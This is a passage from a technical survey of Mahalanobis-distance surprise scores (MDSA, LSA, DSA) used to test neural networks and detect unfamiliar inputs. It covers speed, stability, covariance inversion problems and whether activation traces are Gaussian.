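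Kim and colleagues solved this by applying the network's own enlargement step to the feature layer instead of to the class scores. Each pixel then had both a label and a vector of d features to serve as its activation trace. The enlargement adds no information, though, and it produces 64 pixels for every original position. The traces of neighbouring pixels are therefore far from independent, and a sample of pixels contains less variety than the same number of independent traces would.

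Even with MDSA, they did not use every pixel. The procedure had these steps:

1. Choose 10,000 training images at random and take 100 pixels of each class from each image. Since few images contain every class, this yielded between 265,000 and 1 million traces per class.
2. Choose 10,000 of these traces per class, and use them to fit the kernel density for LSA or the mean and covariance matrix for MDSA.
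3. For a new image, take 1,000 pixels from each class that the network predicts, and score each pixel against that class.
4. Average the pixel scores to get one score per class for the image. For a group of classes, such as lanes of different colors, standardize the class scores and average them.

Scoring by predicted class has a drawback when the network fails to detect an object. If it labels a whole car as road, none of the car's pixels enter the vehicle score. They can raise only the road score, which averages them with many ordinary pixels.

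### Speed and agreement with LSA

LSA processed an average of 249 pixels per second and MDSA processed 54,980, about 220 times as many. At these rates, scoring every pixel of one image would take LSA more than 11 minutes and MDSA about three seconds. Kim and colleagues describe this measurement as simple profiling, and later studies measured speed more carefully.

MDSA also ordered the inputs almost exactly as LSA did. The Spearman rank correlation between their orderings, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were unrelated, was above 0.98 for every class and group of classes. Kim and colleagues concluded that MDSA could replace LSA and require much less computation.

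A single Gaussian agrees well with LSA, even though LSA assumes no particular shape. This may be partly because Kim and colleagues used the Python library SciPy for LSA. SciPy gives each bump the covariance matrix of the whole data set, shrunk by a factor, whereas Feinman and colleagues used round bumps. LSA therefore already allows for the spread and correlations of the traces, as the Mahalanobis distance does.

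By default, SciPy sets the factor by Scott's rule, which Kim and colleagues had used in 2018:

h = n^(−1/(d + 4))

where n is the number of traces. With 10,000 traces, h is 0.22 in two dimensions, so each bump is about a fifth as wide as the cloud. In 64 dimensions h is 0.87, and each bump is nearly as wide as the cloud itself. An average of such wide bumps can't show much detail. If the traces are Gaussian, it is approximately another Gaussian with the same mean and with the covariance matrix multiplied by 1 + h², so LSA and MDSA rank inputs in the same order apart from sampling error. If the traces form several clusters, the bumps blur them together. The SciPy documentation warns that distributions with more than one peak tend to come out too smooth.

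The agreement is therefore good evidence that MDSA can replace LSA as testers computed it, but it does little to show that the traces are Gaussian. Weiss and Tonella also classify MDSA, despite its name, as a faster alternative to LSA for estimating how likely a trace is.

### Surprise and segmentation quality

Kim and colleagues tested whether surprising images were harder for the network by comparing each image's surprise scores with its intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions of a class, divided by the number in at least one of them. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. A perfect match gives 1, so if surprising images are harder, surprise scores should correlate negatively with IoU.

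| Class or group | Test images | LSA and IoU | MDSA and IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,186 | −0.715 | −0.718 |
| Road markers | 1,022 | −0.592 | −0.608 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.639 | −0.556 |
| Lanes | 2,169 | −0.500 | −0.456 |
| Void | 1,058 | −0.214 | −0.224 |

All the correlations are negative, and those for road are strong. The weak result for "void" was expected, because the first data set used this label for everything beyond the road, which has no consistent appearance. MDSA did slightly better than LSA on road and road markers but noticeably worse on vehicles, where mistakes can be most dangerous. A difference of this size is possible even though the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.98.

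The most surprising images showed complex shadows, several vehicles, or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising ones mostly showed empty road. Kim and colleagues suggest that engineers could use such patterns to decide what to film next, before anyone labels the new images.

These correlations measure how well surprise tracks difficulty among Hyundai's own road scenes. The training and test images came from the same kind of video, recorded by fisheye cameras on the company's vehicle, and the networks were all Hyundai's. Kim and colleagues did not test how well MDSA separated familiar images from those of a known different source, such as another type of camera or another country, so the study has no AUROC to compare with those of Lee and colleagues. A low IoU also doesn't show that an image is out-of-distribution.

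### Skipping labels

Kim and colleagues then simulated a tester who labels only the more surprising test images and accepts the network's output on the others as correct. They counted an accepted output as an error if its IoU for the class was below a threshold, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9.

With a threshold of 0.5, the tester could skip up to half of the images. Fewer than 5% of the skipped images contained an error for vehicles, and the same was true for lanes and for road markers. When the tester skipped 40% of the images, their average IoU for vehicles was almost 0.9. At Google's price, labeling all 2,186 test images would cost $29,000 to $57,000, so skipping half would save roughly $14,000 to $28,000.

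How attractive this is depends on the IoU threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share two-thirds of their pixels. The share of errors grows as the threshold rises. In Kim and colleagues' plots, the scale ends at 20% for a threshold of 0.5 but runs to 100% for 0.8 and 0.9.

The same plots allow a rough comparison with skipping images at random. Random skipping would, on average, give the network's overall error rate, which the plots show at the point where the tester labels nothing. With the threshold at 0.5, this rate was about 20% at most. MDSA reduced the errors among skipped images, but most of the network's outputs would have passed at this threshold anyway.

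A tester can't know from surprise scores alone how many images are safe to leave unlabelled. Kim and colleagues could measure the errors because they already had all the labels, and they recommend a pilot study for each new network. They report results separately for each class, but a tester has to decide about whole images, and an image with familiar vehicles may still have unusual lane markings.

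### Mixed results from retraining

In the last experiment, Kim and colleagues used a second, larger collection of road images to test whether surprising images are also the best ones to add to the training data. They trained a base network on 16,750 images and selected extra ones from a pool of 24,898 others that showed vehicles. The extra images came from the most surprising 30%, the least surprising 30%, or the whole pool at random. They added 1,675, 3,375 or 5,025 images from each source and trained a network on each enlarged set. The table gives the average IoU for vehicle bodies on 10,000 test images, which was 0.383 for the base network.

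| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Extra images helped however they were chosen, but the best way to choose them depended on how many were added. Images with high surprise scores worked best for the smallest addition, images with low scores for the middle one, and randomly chosen images for the largest. The same choices were best for vehicle wheels, which the researchers measured separately in the same networks.

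Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that surprising images help most when engineers can add only a few, and that variety among the new images matters more when they can add many. The data support this only weakly. They trained one network for each combination, and in the smallest addition, high-surprise images outperformed low-surprise images by only 0.002 IoU. Doubling the number of high-surprise images lowered the IoU by 0.008, which is hard to explain except as variation between training runs. The experiment would need several runs per combination to show whether choosing images by surprise works better than choosing them at random.

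## 2021–2023: variants of the testing score, and how fast and stable they are

The Hyundai study fitted a separate Gaussian to the pixels of each class. Over the next three years, testers applied the Mahalanobis distance to image classifiers and language models, and tried other ways of dividing up the training traces. They also measured more carefully how long surprise scores take to compute, and looked at how much the scores change with less training data or a newly trained network.

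### One Gaussian, one per class or one per cluster

All versions of MDSA use the same distance, but they take the mean and the covariance matrix from different sets of training traces.

The simplest version fits one Gaussian to all training traces. It needs no classes, so it also works for a network that predicts a steering angle. For classifiers, per-class MDSA (PC-MDSA) fits one Gaussian to each class and measures a new trace against the class that the network predicts. Kim and colleagues use PC-MDSA by default in their 2023 evaluation because an input can be surprising for its predicted class but not for the training set as a whole. For example, if a network classifies a picture as a cat but its trace is typical of dogs, a single Gaussian may give it a low score, while PC-MDSA gives it a high one.

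Multimodal MDSA (MMDSA) groups the traces with k-means, regardless of class. K-means places k centres among the traces, assigns each trace to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its traces, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Each cluster then has its own mean and covariance matrix, and a new trace's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the closest cluster. "Multimodal" here means that the distribution has several peaks, not that the data mixes text and images. Weiss and Tonella also tested PC-MMDSA, which clusters the traces of each class separately.

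Every division of the training set leaves fewer traces for each covariance matrix. The table shows this for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100.

| Version | Traces for each covariance matrix |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 50,000 |
| One per cluster (MMDSA), 10 clusters | about 5,000 |
| One per class (PC-MDSA) | about 500 |
| One per cluster within each class (PC-MMDSA), 3 clusters | about 170 |

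A covariance matrix for 64 activations has 2,080 different entries to estimate, so the finer divisions can run short of data.

Three papers from 2026 still use the per-class version. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* applies it to language models for code, and *FuzzInsight* uses it to measure test coverage. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* includes PC-MDSA and PC-MMDSA among 23 methods for ordering tests.

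### Clusters in language models

Kim and Yoo (2021) proposed MMDSA in *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models* after plotting activation traces in two dimensions. Each class formed one cluster in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, but traces with the same label split into several groups in a network that labels the names in a sentence.

A single Gaussian describes activations badly when they form separate groups. Suppose one neuron's activations fall into two equally large groups with means −5 and 5, each with variance 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26, so a typical activation of 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.98, while an activation of 0, which almost never occurs, has a distance of 0. With one Gaussian per group, their distances to the nearest group mean are 0 and 5, so the rare activation correctly gets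 the larger distance.

K-means needs to know the number of clusters in advance. Kim and Yoo chose it with the silhouette index, which compares a trace's average distance A to the other members of its cluster with its average distance B to the nearest other cluster:

S = (B − A) / max(A, B)

A trace with A = 2 and B = 8 has an index of 0.75. They tried several numbers of clusters and kept the one with the highest average index.

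Sentences vary in length, so the researchers also had to decide what counts as one trace. For text classification, they took one trace per text. For named entity recognition, which marks words as people, places or organisations, they took one per word. For question answering, they joined the traces of the first and last words of the answer.

Kim and Yoo then added test inputs in order of increasing surprise and plotted the network's accuracy on the growing set. If surprise indicates difficulty, accuracy should start high and fall. Surprise measured with a single Gaussian showed this pattern on film reviews and news articles. It did worse on a set of film phrases with five grades of sentiment, but the network classified only 44.6% of those phrases correctly.

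Named entities were harder. For one network, MDSA could not separate easy organisation names from difficult ones. Clustered scores did better than single-Gaussian ones in many of the comparisons. Question answering also remained difficult. The BiDAF network was about equally accurate on questions with high and low MDSA, and clustering reduced this problem but did not solve it.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge because Kim and Yoo compare the scores by the shape of their curves and give no summary number. Their MDSA formula uses one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole training set, so clustering may have helped partly by separating the classes, which PC-MDSA does without k-means. Clustering also adds randomness, since k-means can find different clusters from different starting points. Kim and Yoo averaged each score over five runs to reduce this effect.

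### Computing time

In 2023, Kim and colleagues timed all three surprise scores on networks of very different sizes. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits, and Dave-2 and Chauffeur are networks that predict steering angles. DSA requires classes, so it was not timed on the steering networks. The paper also reports no DSA times for ImageNet.

| Data or network | LSA (seconds) | DSA (seconds) | MDSA (seconds) |
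|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84 | 494 | 8 |
| SVHN | 325 | 1,805 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89 | 432 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27 | 333 | 20 |
| Dave-2 | 68 | – | 0.08 |
| Chauffeur | 92 | – | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | 16,276 | – | 15,304 |

MDSA was always the fastest, but its lead over LSA ranged from a factor of about 850 on Dave-2 to 6% on ImageNet. Much of this variation comes from the number of traces LSA compares. With n reference traces of d values each, LSA needs at least n·d multiplications for a new trace and MDSA needs about d², so MDSA's advantage is roughly n/d. For the steering networks, n is about 100,000, the number of images in the whole training set. For the digits, n is about 5,000, the number of images in one class, and d is 128, so n/d is about 39. In CIFAR-100, a class has only 500 images and d is 64, so n/d is about 8. Actual speed-ups are often smaller than these ratios because both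 scores also have fixed costs.

The ImageNet times include the forward passes, in which the network processes 1.28 million training images to produce the activation traces. Kim and colleagues report that these passes took 67% of the time for LSA and 72% for MDSA, or about 11,000 seconds in each case. The remaining work, which depends on the choice of score, took about 5,400 seconds for LSA and 4,300 for MDSA, so MDSA reduced it by only a fifth. The times for Dave-2 can hardly include forward passes, since no network could process 100,000 camera images in 0.08 seconds on the desktop hardware they used.

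The near-tie on ImageNet matters to a tester who scores one test set and then changes the network. But an operator who monitors a network in service needs to collect the training traces only once. The network produces a trace for each new input as it processes it, so the only extra work is the quick distance calculation.

A score's speed can depend as much on its code as on its formula. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the original code for LSA and DSA to process many inputs at once and use several processor cores. On one desktop computer, the time for DSA on 10,000 digits fell from 132 seconds to 4, while LSA still took 12. DSA is the slowest score in the table above, but it was faster than LSA in this test.

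That speed requires memory. Weiss and Tonella calculate that DSA could need 98.3 GB with 60,000 training digits, traces of 1,600 values, eight parallel threads and batches of 32 inputs. A covariance matrix for 1,600 activations takes up about 10 MB at the same precision, or about 100 MB for ten classes.

Weiss and Tonella timed the per-class versions on MNIST, using an otherwise idle machine. PC-MDSA took 60 seconds, PC-MMDSA 134, PC-LSA 152 and DSA 1,060. MDSA was only 2.5 times as fast as LSA, compared with 11 times in the evaluation by Kim and colleagues. A likely reason is that Weiss and Tonella used longer traces. With 6,000 images per class and 1,600 activations, the ratio of images to activations (n/d) was less than 4. Scores based on softmax probabilities took less than two seconds because they need neither hidden activations nor training traces.

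### Which step of the preparation costs most

Preparing MDSA from N training traces of d values each takes time of order N·d² + d^2.373. The second term is the time needed to invert the covariance matrix with the fastest algorithm known in theory. Kim and colleagues conclude that this term dominates because d^0.373 is typically greater than N.

This condition almost never holds. With N = 50,000, it requires

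d > 50,000^(1/0.373) ≈ 4 trillion

activations. The largest network in the evaluation, the ImageNet classifier, has 76,267 neurons altogether. Even if a trace included every one of them, d^0.373 would be only 66, so the inversion would dominate only with fewer than 66 training images.

Ordinary software inverts matrices with methods whose number of operations grows roughly as d³. Inverting the covariance matrix therefore takes more operations than computing it when d is greater than N, which Kim and colleagues describe as typical, but in that case the matrix has no inverse. When the inverse exists, computing the covariance matrix usually takes more operations. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, 128 activations and ten classes, computing the covariance matrices takes about 820 million multiplications, and inverting all ten takes about 21 million.

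### Less training data

The word "stable" has three meanings in this literature. A score is numerically stable if rounding errors hardly affect it. It is stable under sampling if it ranks test inputs in nearly the same order when computed from a random subset of the training data as when computed from all of it. It is stable under retraining if it works equally well on another network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

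Kim and colleagues tested how stable each score is under sampling by computing it from random samples of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the training data, with 20 samples at each size. They measured the Spearman rank correlation between these scores and the scores from the full training set. The table shows the results for the 10% samples, along with the average number of training traces left in each class.

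| Data | Traces per class | LSA | DSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| SVHN | 730 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | failed | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet | 130 | failed | – | 0.75 |

With 500 or more traces per class, MDSA is the most stable score, because its mean and covariance matrix average over many traces and change little when most of them are removed. DSA depends on single nearest neighbours, and a 10% sample leaves out nine out of ten of those. Even so, Weiss and colleagues found that using only a third of the MNIST training data lowered DSA's AUROC for detecting adversarial images by less than one percentage point.

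On CIFAR-100, MDSA's correlation falls to 0.64, although Kim and colleagues describe the correlations in their table of small data sets as all above 0.80. The cause is very likely that there are too few traces. The chosen layer has 64 activations, but 50 traces, once their mean is subtracted, can vary in at most 49 independent directions. The estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 15 directions, and the formula would have to divide by zero. LSA fails for the same reason, because SciPy's version also needs the inverse of the covariance matrix. DSA does not use a covariance matrix, and its correlation remains at 0.83.

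MDSA returned scores even though the covariance matrix has no inverse. Software can do this by using a substitute for the inverse, or because rounding errors turn zero variances into tiny positive numbers. Dividing by tiny variances produces enormous distances, so rounding errors may determine which image gets the highest surprise score.

Having slightly more traces than activations is not enough either. If 64 independent Gaussian activations all have a true variance of 1, random matrix theory predicts that the smallest estimated variance in any direction will be about 0.12 with 150 traces and about 0.41 with 500. The distance divides by these variances, so it exaggerates novelty in the directions where the sample varied least. In the CIFAR-100 test, the correlation was already 0.96 with 150 traces per class and 0.99 with 250. These correlations compare each sample with the full set of 500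 traces per class, which itself gives only a rough estimate of the smallest variances.

On small data sets, saving time is little reason to take such a risk. Using 10% of the training data made DSA 9 to 13 times faster but MDSA at most 2.5 times faster, since MDSA processes the training traces only once. On ImageNet, the 10% sample cut MDSA's time from more than four hours to 27 minutes, mainly by avoiding forward passes. A 30% sample took 78 minutes and had a correlation of 0.96.

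### The missing inverse in the 2023 formula

The formula for MDSA in the 2023 evaluation appears to omit the inverse. It reads

MDSA(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ C (x − μ)]

where C is the covariance matrix. In the Hyundai study, Kim and colleagues print the inverse, as do Kim and Yoo, and the 2023 evaluation itself discusses the cost of inversion. The omission is therefore probably a misprint and not a mistake in the experiments.

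A programmer who copied the formula would get a very different score. In the earlier example of two neurons with variance 1 and covariance 0.9, the correct distances are 2.05 for (2, 2) and 8.94 for (2, −2). Without the inverse, the squared values are

(2, 2): 4 + 4 + 2 · 0.9 · 4 = 15.2

(2, −2): 4 + 4 − 2 · 0.9 · 4 = 0.8

and the scores are 3.90 and 0.89. The order is reversed, because the uninverted matrix gives most weight to the directions in which the training traces vary most.

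### What to do when the matrix has no inverse

An extreme case shows how the common remedies differ. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations in the training data, each with variance 1. Because the activations are always equal, their covariance is also 1 and the covariance matrix has no inverse. The point (2, −2) should get a high score, since the two activations never differed in training.

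Shrinkage mixes the covariance matrix with a simpler one:

Σ′ = (1 − λ)Σ + λvI

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix (1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere), and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the covariance falls from 1 to 0.9, which gives the matrix of the earlier example, and the distance of (2, −2) is 8.94. With λ = 0.01 the distance is 28.3, and with λ = 0.2 it is 6.3. λ therefore determines how strongly a departure counts in a direction where the training data don't vary. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates λ from the data, and statsmodels, a Python library for statistics, includes a version of it. For LSA, Weiss and Tonella similarly add a small number to each variance on the diagonal.

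A pseudo-inverse inverts the nonzero variances and ignores directions with zero variance. In the example, (2, 2) gets a distance of 2, but (2, −2), the most unusual point, gets a distance of 0, the same as the mean. The calculation gives no error message. Software also needs a cutoff below which it treats a variance as zero. A direction whose variance is just above the cutoff has a huge influence on the score, while one just below it has none. Weiss and Tonella fitted MDSA with scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library whose robust covariance estimator stores a pseudo-inverse.

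Testers have most often dropped neurons with low variance. Kim and colleagues advise users of their LSA code to raise the variance threshold from its default of 0.00001 if they get invalid or infinite numbers. This removes neurons that are almost always off, which would otherwise dominate the distance because their variances are small. If such a neuron has variance 0.00001 and is uncorrelated with the others, an activation one unit from its mean adds 100,000 to the squared distance.

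Dropping neurons can also improve detection. Kim and colleagues report that on MNIST, a threshold of 0.001 left 70 of 128 neurons and raised MDSA's AUROC for Carlini and Wagner's attack from 85.9% to 90.1%. On CIFAR-10, the same threshold raised the AUROC from 65.3% to 72.5% for one attack but lowered it from 54.5% to 46.3% for another. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, it removed no neurons.

These improvements are compatible with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that the distance works mainly because of directions with small variance, since a direction can combine many neurons. In the example with covariance 0.9, both neurons have variance 1, yet the variance across the band is only 0.1. A threshold on single neurons leaves that direction in place. It also can't repair the matrix of two identical neurons, because each of them varies normally.

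The tied covariance of Lee and colleagues avoids most of the shortage of traces by pooling the classes. With 10% of CIFAR-100, it uses about 5,000 traces instead of 50 to estimate the same 64 × 64 matrix. Detection software commonly pools the classes this way, as in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*. The pooled matrix still has no inverse if two neurons have identical activations in every class.

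Pooling also discards real differences in variance between classes. Suppose two equally common classes have variances of 4 and 1 along some direction, and each has a trace three units from its class mean. The trace is 1.5 standard deviations away in the wider class and 3 in the narrower. The shared variance is 2.5, so the tied version gives both traces a distance of 1.9. Whether this loss matters more than the errors in estimating separate matrices depends on how much the classes differ and how many traces each has.

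The *Surprise Adequacy* documentation page for dnn-tip, the software that Weiss and Tonella released, describes MDSA as numerically stable and recommends it over LSA, whose density estimation is not stable. MDSA fails less often, but the CIFAR-100 result shows that it can return unreliable scores without raising an error. LSA's failures can also go unnoticed in this software, because it returns a surprise of 0 when the density estimation fails. That is a possible LSA value, since a negative log density can be positive, negative or zero.

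### Training the same network again

Weiss and colleagues trained 100 networks with the same design on MNIST and measured how well each network's surprise scores detected adversarial digits and digits with realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast.

| Altered images | Score | Average AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | DSA | 97.1% | 0.8 points |
| Adversarial | LSA | 92.4% | 1.4 points |
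| Corrupted | DSA | 83.5% | 0.3 points |
| Corrupted | LSA | 77.9% | 0.8 points |

LSA's AUROC for adversarial digits ranged from 88.2% to 96.3% across networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. A researcher who trains only one network could therefore report a difference of several points that would not appear in another training run. The spread also depended on the kernel width in the density estimate, and the default, Scott's rule, kept the spread low. Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several networks and averaging the results.

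They tested only LSA and DSA and left a comparison with MDSA to future work, so their finding doesn't establish whether the Mahalanobis distance is stable under retraining. MDSA agrees closely with LSA, so it could plausibly be unstable too, but the fixed shape of a Gaussian could also reduce the instability.

The experiment also measures how stable the AUROC is, not how stable the scores of individual images are. Two networks can have the same AUROC but give their highest scores to different images. A tester who uses surprise to choose 100 images for labelling would need to know how much the two networks' top 100 images overlap.

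Weiss and Tonella later included PC-MDSA in experiments with 100 networks for each of four data sets. They report averages and significance tests for the main comparisons. These are much firmer evidence than single runs, but they don't show how much MDSA's results varied between networks.

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) shows that a language model's Mahalanobis scores differ between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The paper criticises earlier studies for ranking detectors on a single model, and tests each model at six checkpoints and with three random seeds. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), five separately trained ImageNet classifiers all performed well on familiar images, but several detectors worked much better with some classifiers than with others.

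Deliberate changes to training have large effects too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 models trained in different ways. When the paper leaves out the unfamiliar images that most resemble the training data, the particular pairing of model and detector accounts for 33% of the variation in results. A detector's good result on one model is therefore limited evidence that it will work well on another.

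### Agreement between scores and the choice of layer

In the Hyundai study, MDSA and LSA ranked inputs almost identically, with correlations above 0.98. Kim and colleagues found weaker agreement in 2023.

| Data or network | LSA and MDSA | LSA and DSA | DSA and MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SVHN | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
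| Dave-2 | 0.73 | – | – |
| Chauffeur | 0.88 | – | – |

MDSA is still a reasonable replacement for LSA on most of these networks, but on MNIST and Dave-2 a tester would often select different inputs with MDSA than with LSA. On CIFAR-10, DSA scores have almost no relation to the other scores.

On adversarial CIFAR-10 images made with a version of the BIM attack, MDSA had an AUROC of 99.3% and DSA only 65.6%. On those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, MDSA had 48.9%, no better than chance, while DSA had 79.9%. This attack changes images very little, which probably leaves their traces near the boundary between two classes. DSA responds to such boundaries because it divides by the distance to the nearest other class. MDSA can miss these traces because a trace near a boundary can still have an ordinary Mahalanobis distance from the mean of its predicted class.

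All of these figures come from one layer per network, and another layer could give quite different results. Kim and colleagues computed each score in every layer, fitted a simple classifier on 1% of the original and adversarial images, and tested it on the rest. The deepest layer gave the best detection in only 17 of 57 combinations of network, score and attack. No other layer was reliably best, and the best choice varied with the attack. Testers can try several layers if they have examples of the expected problem, but there is no dependable rule for choosing a layer without them.

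### MDSA as the default

Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it needs the least computation and its rankings correlate positively with those of the other scores, not because it detects better. On MNIST, without a variance threshold, DSA had a higher AUROC than MDSA for all five attacks, by 3 to 17 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, MDSA was better for all four attacks tested, by less than 5 points. The recommendation is strongest for large training sets with many examples per class, where MDSA is fast and its covariance matrices are reliable. For a data set like CIFAR-100, MDSA saves little time compared with LSA, and the tester needs to check that each class has many more traces than the layer has activations.

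The 2023 evaluation also repeated the experiments on choosing images for further training, with 20 runs for each setting. The researchers again drew 100 altered images from one of four ranges of surprise, from narrow to full. The full range gave the best average result in 39 of 66 settings, more than the 16 or 17 expected if all four ranges were equally good. But the differences were mostly small, and no pattern held across attacks and scores. On CIFAR-100, further training reduced accuracy on images from two of the four attacks, whichever score and range the researchers used. Kim and colleagues now advise against using surprise alone to choose training images, a more cautious position than they took in 2018.

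## 2020–2026: testing the assumption that each class is Gaussian

Lee and colleagues' detector and MDSA, the software testing method, both summarize a class's training traces with a mean and a covariance matrix. If the traces are Gaussian, this loses no information about their distribution. Since 2020, several groups have checked whether the traces are Gaussian and how well the score works when they aren't.

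### Four requirements

The assumption has four parts, and each can fail while the others hold. The density of each class's traces should have a single peak. It should fall off at the Gaussian rate, so that extreme traces are as rare as the formula predicts. If the score uses a tied covariance, all classes should have the same covariance matrix. There must also be enough training traces to estimate the matrix well.

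| Requirement | Tied covariance | Per-class covariance |
|---|---|---|
| One peak per class | needed | needed |
| Gaussian tails | needed for probabilities, not for ranking | needed for probabilities, not for ranking |
| Equal covariance across classes | needed | not needed |
| Enough data | many more traces than activations in total | many more traces than activations in every class |

The per-class version drops the third requirement but makes the fourth much harder to meet.

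Heavy tails matter less for ranking inputs than for setting a threshold. Suppose a class has the same elliptical contours as a Gaussian but follows Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. In one dimension, about one activation in 840 then lies more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with one in 15,800 for a Gaussian. An operator who used the Gaussian formula to set a threshold at four standard deviations would get 19 times as many false alarms as expected. But the density still falls steadily as the Mahalanobis distance grows, so the distance ranks the activations of this class correctly.

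A second peak in a class's distribution, or unequal covariances between classes, changes how the score ranks inputs. The score may still be useful, because AUROC only compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones and isn't affected by the order of the familiar inputs among themselves. If the unfamiliar traces lie far from every class, a rough ellipse is enough to detect them.

### Peaks and tails in trained networks

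*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tested the first two requirements in six image networks. It applied Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether values have more than one peak, along the direction in which each class varies most. It measured the tails with excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and positive when extreme values are more common.

| Network | Classes with more than one peak | Excess kurtosis of the median class |
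|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 10.8% | 0.12 |
| DINOv2 | 24.4% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 24.0% | 1.09 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 8.1% | 1.10 |
| Swin-B | 22.0% | 2.07 |

In every network, at least three-quarters of the classes passed the test for a single peak. The test can flag up to about 5% of single-peaked classes by chance, so the figure for ResNet-50 is little evidence of extra peaks. However, the test covered only one direction per class and would miss peaks separated along another.

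Tails varied more, with the typical class close to Gaussian in ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 but heavy-tailed in the other four networks. The t distribution in the example above has an excess kurtosis of 1, about the same as the typical class in ResNet-50. DINOv2 has nearly Gaussian tails but the largest share of classes with more than one peak, so the two failures don't always occur together.

Another way to check the tails is to compare the squared Mahalanobis distances with the chi-squared distribution they would follow if the data were Gaussian. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) did this for the eight-number codes that a network produces from images. Most of the distances matched the chi-squared distribution with 8 degrees of freedom. The deviations were mainly in the extreme tails, where an operator who wants few false alarms has to set the threshold. These codes aren't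 divided into classes, so the result is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

Formal tests of normality are usually less favorable to the assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) tested the ten logits of a digit classifier and rejected normality for all of them, with p-values close to zero. If the last hidden layer were Gaussian within each class, the logits of an ordinary network would be too, because they are a linear function of that layer. But a Bayesian neural network draws its weights at random, which can make the logits non-Gaussian even if the hidden layer is Gaussian.

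Such tests also give little indication of how large a deviation is. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) argues that Mardia's test, a standard test based on skewness and kurtosis, rejects normality too readily when there are many dimensions and samples, even if the deviations are harmless in practice. It instead uses t-SNE to map the traces to two dimensions and draws Gaussian ellipses over the map. This is weak evidence that the classes are Gaussian, because t-SNE keeps neighbours together but distorts distances and densities, so a cluster that looks elliptical on the map may not be elliptical in the layer.

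### Unequal covariances and the directions that matter

Kamoi and Kobayashi considered the tied covariance implausible because a softmax classifier compares a trace with each class through an inner product, which depends largely on the angle between the trace and the class's weights. Each class's traces therefore tend to spread out along their own ray from the origin. Kamoi and Kobayashi showed this in a digit classifier with two neurons in its last hidden layer, where the shared ellipse fitted the classes badly. If one class is stretched horizontally and another vertically, for example, the pooled covariance can give a circle, which fits neither class.

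*Mahalanobis++* found a related problem in larger networks. In SwinV2-B, an image classifier, shorter activation traces had smaller Mahalanobis distances whether or not the input was familiar, so unfamiliar images with short traces passed as familiar. Quantile plots also showed the activations departing from the shared Gaussian. Dividing each trace by its length reduced both problems.

To find out why the distance worked anyway, Kamoi and Kobayashi took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and split the 512 directions of its last hidden layer by variance. The nine directions with the largest variance accounted for about 70% of the total. They measured how well different parts of the distance detected SVHN's house numbers.

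| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest class mean, all 512 directions | 93.9% |
| The same, only the 9 directions of largest variance | 88.1% |
| The same, only the other 503 directions | 94.1% |
| Distance to one overall mean, all 512 directions | 93.9% |
| The same, only the 503 directions of smallest variance | 93.9% |
| Euclidean distance to the overall mean | 89.3% |

Leaving out the nine largest directions did not make out-of-distribution detection worse, but it made classification much worse. A logistic regression on the other 503 directions classified only 20.5% of images correctly, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. One on the nine largest alone classified 94.1% correctly, the same as one on all 512.

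Much of this follows from how the distance is calculated. Dividing by the variance makes every direction contribute exactly 1, on average, to the squared distance of the training traces. Nine of the 512 directions therefore contribute less than 2% of the average squared distance, however much of the original variance they hold. This is true whether or not the traces are Gaussian.

It also helps explain why a single Gaussian did as well as ten. Fitting a single Gaussian badly violates the requirement that the data have one peak, since the classes form separate clusters. But ten class means can differ in at most nine independent directions. In the hundreds of remaining directions, all classes have the same mean, so subtracting the wrong one changes nothing there, and the error affects only a small part of the distance.

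Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the distance does not measure the network's confidence in its classification, although the argument from the softmax had suggested that it does. If so, the distance should complement ODIN, which does measure that confidence. They fitted detectors for the CIFAR-10 ResNet on SVHN images and tested them on LSUN scenes. The AUROC was 86.1% for the distance, 81.1% for ODIN and 98.4% for the two combined.

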